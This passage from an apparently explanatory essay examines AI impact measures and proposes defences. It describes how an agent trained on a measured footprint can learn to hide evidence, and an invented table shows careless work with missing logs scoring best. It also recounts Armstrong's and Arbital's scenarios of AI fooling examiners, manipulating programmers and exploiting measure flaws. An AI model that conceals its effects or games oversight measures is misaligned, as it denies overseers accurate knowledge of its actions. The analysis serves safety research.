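*Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, which applies the method to exam fairness, gives a common scale for D, from 1 (detection is almost certain) to 10 (detection is almost impossible).

Here are two faults the agent's new code could introduce into the slow report. The first stops the report from loading on Monday morning. The second omits some refunds, so weekly sales look $500 higher than they are. Weekly sales normally vary with a standard deviation of $10,000. The ratings are invented, with severity and occurrence set equal so that only detection differs. The footprint is the total variation distance for staff who see one week's report.

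| Fault | S | O | D | Risk priority number | Footprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report fails to load | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 | about 1 |
| Report omits refunds | 5 | 4 | 9 | 180 | 0.02 |

The missing refunds rank as nine times as urgent under FMEA but count for almost nothing under the footprint measure. Under the 2-standard-deviation rule, staff who averaged the weekly totals would need 1,600 weeks, or about 31 years, to notice the error. By then it would add up to $800,000.

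The scores disagree because they use detectability for different purposes. In FMEA, the severity rating already covers the size of the harm, and D measures whether anyone would catch the fault in time. *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign of the intraoperative frozen-section specimen*, a hospital study, defines D as the likelihood of identifying a failure before the next step or before it causes harm. A footprint measure has no severity rating, so it uses detectability to estimate the size of the harm.

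Even within engineering, whether a fault scores higher for being easy or hard to detect depends on the purpose of the score. *Leveraging FMMEA for Digital Twin Development* reverses the detection scale, giving 5 to the faults that are easiest to detect and 1 to the hardest. It uses the scores to choose which faults a computer model of an oil well should track, and such a model can track only what sensors pick up. The reversed scale is sensible for that purpose but would be a bad way to decide which faults to worry about.

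*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the method to an AI system that has learned to trick its human reviewers. It rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but not zero, and detection as extremely unlikely, because the deception works only if reviewers don't notice it. On the usual scale, where harder detection raises the score, the result is extreme, and the paper treats it as a reason to invest in more study and prevention.

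A company could use both meanings by assigning each to a different observer. It would use its strongest observer, such as an engineer who compares the report with the refund records, to estimate the size of an effect, and the staff who normally read the report to estimate whether anyone will catch a fault in time. For the missing refunds, the distance is close to 1 for the engineer and 0.02 for the staff. A single detectability score can't show gaps like that, which deserve the most attention.

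### When an agent learns from the score

So far the agent has done nothing to influence what observers see. That may change if a developer includes the measured footprint in its training score, because the agent can lower that measurement either by having fewer effects or by leaving less evidence of them. In this invented example, the training score is the task score minus the measured footprint. Careful work takes more effort than removing evidence, so it lowers the task score more.

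| How the agent works | Task score after effort | True footprint | Footprint in the agent's own log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessly | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Carefully | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Carelessly, with evidence missing | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.85 |

Training would favour the last row, even without any intention to deceive. If a company tries 20 agents and keeps the one with the smallest recorded footprint, it may choose one whose logging is broken.

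In Armstrong's *Reduced impact AI*, low impact is closely related to concealment, because the penalty rewards the AI for making the future look as if it had never run. The AI works in a private room, and after an hour the operators overwrite its mind and shake the room vigorously. Armstrong explains that the room is meant to give the AI "the option of pretending it never existed", not to confine it. Without the room, the publicity around switching the AI on would be an enormous impact by itself.

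Armstrong saw that an ordinary examiner could miss an AI's effects, because the AI might be able to hide them from people or nobody might be left to look. He therefore makes the examiner the ideal reasoner, imagined as a much more powerful version of the AI.

A commenter objected that the AI could do as it liked for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong replied that the AI would have to fool an intelligence greater than itself. It would also need to recreate the art and engineering that people would have produced in those years, and deal with light that had already left the solar system. This is a good answer if the examiner sees nearly everything, but it offers little protection to a company whose examiner has only a few logs and an afternoon to review them.

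A more ordinary problem is that the worse the records are, the more an agent can do with the same score. In one of Armstrong's own examples, a constant stream of paperclips passes through the room, and the AI could add a few without anyone noticing, "especially if we'd been sloppy about keeping records". Armstrong sees this as an advantage because it lets the AI do a little useful work without a penalty.

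### Keeping the world as it was

An agent can also reduce its footprint by stopping other people from reacting to its work. Arbital calls the general problem "stasis incentives". In one of its examples, an AI alters its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. In another, it spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to how it would have been if the AI had done nothing. It might also build a weather-control system, so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather. These plans take control of whole parts of the world to keep them from changing, whereas offsetting cancels an effect of the task itself.

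These examples concern an AI far more powerful than the one fixing the report, but a weaker agent could have similar incentives. Arbital notes that an AI which plans across several tasks may try to influence its programmers to give it tasks with less impact. It may also prefer that they approve certain consequences in advance, even by mistake, if approved consequences carry no penalty. At the company, an agent that had learned to limit its effects might recommend leaving the slow report alone. It might also write code that colleagues would find awkward to reuse, because anything they built on it would add to the agent's effects.

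The measure penalises good habits for the same reason. Suppose two engineers notice when the agent changes the server setting. If the agent also sends a clear explanation to 12 other colleagues who use the server, the number of people who can detect the change rises from 2 to 14. If it files the explanation where people will still find it in five years, the duration rises too. Yet the explanation makes the change easier to check and reverse. A temporary fix that fails after a week would also score better than a lasting repair, even if another agent then had to make the same fix 51 more times that year.

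Exempting explanations and approved repairs would help with these cases, but someone would have to keep the list of exemptions up to date. An agent trained on the score would also gain from presenting other effects as explanations or repairs.

### Removing the reward for concealment

The most direct remedy is to score the agent using an observer it doesn't control. At the company, this could be a mail provider's log, or a database's own record of changes that the agent has no permission to edit. In the table of totals, an independent observer would see the full 0.5 for careless work with evidence missing. That row's total would fall from 0.85 to 0.45, the lowest of the three, and careful work would have the highest total, at 0.70. Setia and colleagues found a much larger share of harms when they inspected the environment as well as the agent's record, which suggests that real agents' records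 omit a lot that such an observer could find.

An independent observer can still miss effects, however. Nobody interfered with the classifier that examined the panda data, and it still found almost nothing. An agent in training could also learn which effects the observer tends to miss, without ever interfering with it. According to Arbital, an AI can be expected to do this with any imperfect impact measure, because it gains by finding whatever the definition leaves out. A commenter suggested that an AI might even arrange the future to exploit a flaw in the reasoning of Armstrong's hypothetical examiner. Armstrong doubted the specific suggestions but agreed that the general point was worth thinking about.

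The company could instead reward complete records. The agent would list its effects, and auditors would compare a sample of its jobs with independent evidence and impose a penalty for anything missing. Honest records then pay if

chance of an audit × chance that the audit finds the omission × penalty > gain from the omission

If an omission gains the agent 1 point and the company audits 10% of jobs, the penalty needed to deter omissions is just over 11 points when the check finds 90% of them, and more than 200 when it finds 5%. One accidental omission could then outweigh months of good work, and the agent might respond by recording so many trivial details that nobody could find the entries that matter. The agent also can't list effects it doesn't know about. For example, a model that writes lists of numbers has no apparent way to know that they carry its preferences.

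This remedy works only if the footprint score excludes the records themselves. Otherwise the score would both reward and penalise the agent for writing a lasting record.

The company could also use the measure only for review and keep it out of training, much as Arbital proposes showing operators the largest impacts. The agent would then get no reward for having small measured effects, so training would not teach it to conceal them. The company would lose one way to teach the agent restraint, but that seems worthwhile while the measure has such obvious loopholes.

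The separation is hard to maintain, though. If managers keep the agents that cause the fewest reviews, or train the next version on jobs that passed without questions, the measure becomes a training signal again. An agent that can predict when a large footprint will require approval may also keep its footprint small just to finish sooner. The company would at least have to keep review results out of its training data and choose agents by some other standard, such as how often a thorough audit finds errors.

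Pairing the measure with attainable utility, which tracks what an agent has become able to do, covers a different gap. Attainable utility would flag the access token before anyone used it. It might also flag an agent that had quietly gained the power to edit its own logs, since that power would help with many goals.

But the pair would still miss a preference passed to another company's model, because AUP doesn't count the abilities of a model the agent doesn't control. It would also miss the refunds left out of the report, because omitting them gives the agent no new abilities and the staff who read the report would see nothing unusual for decades. To find that error, somebody has to compare the report with the refund records. The company could do this for a random sample of jobs, whatever their grades.
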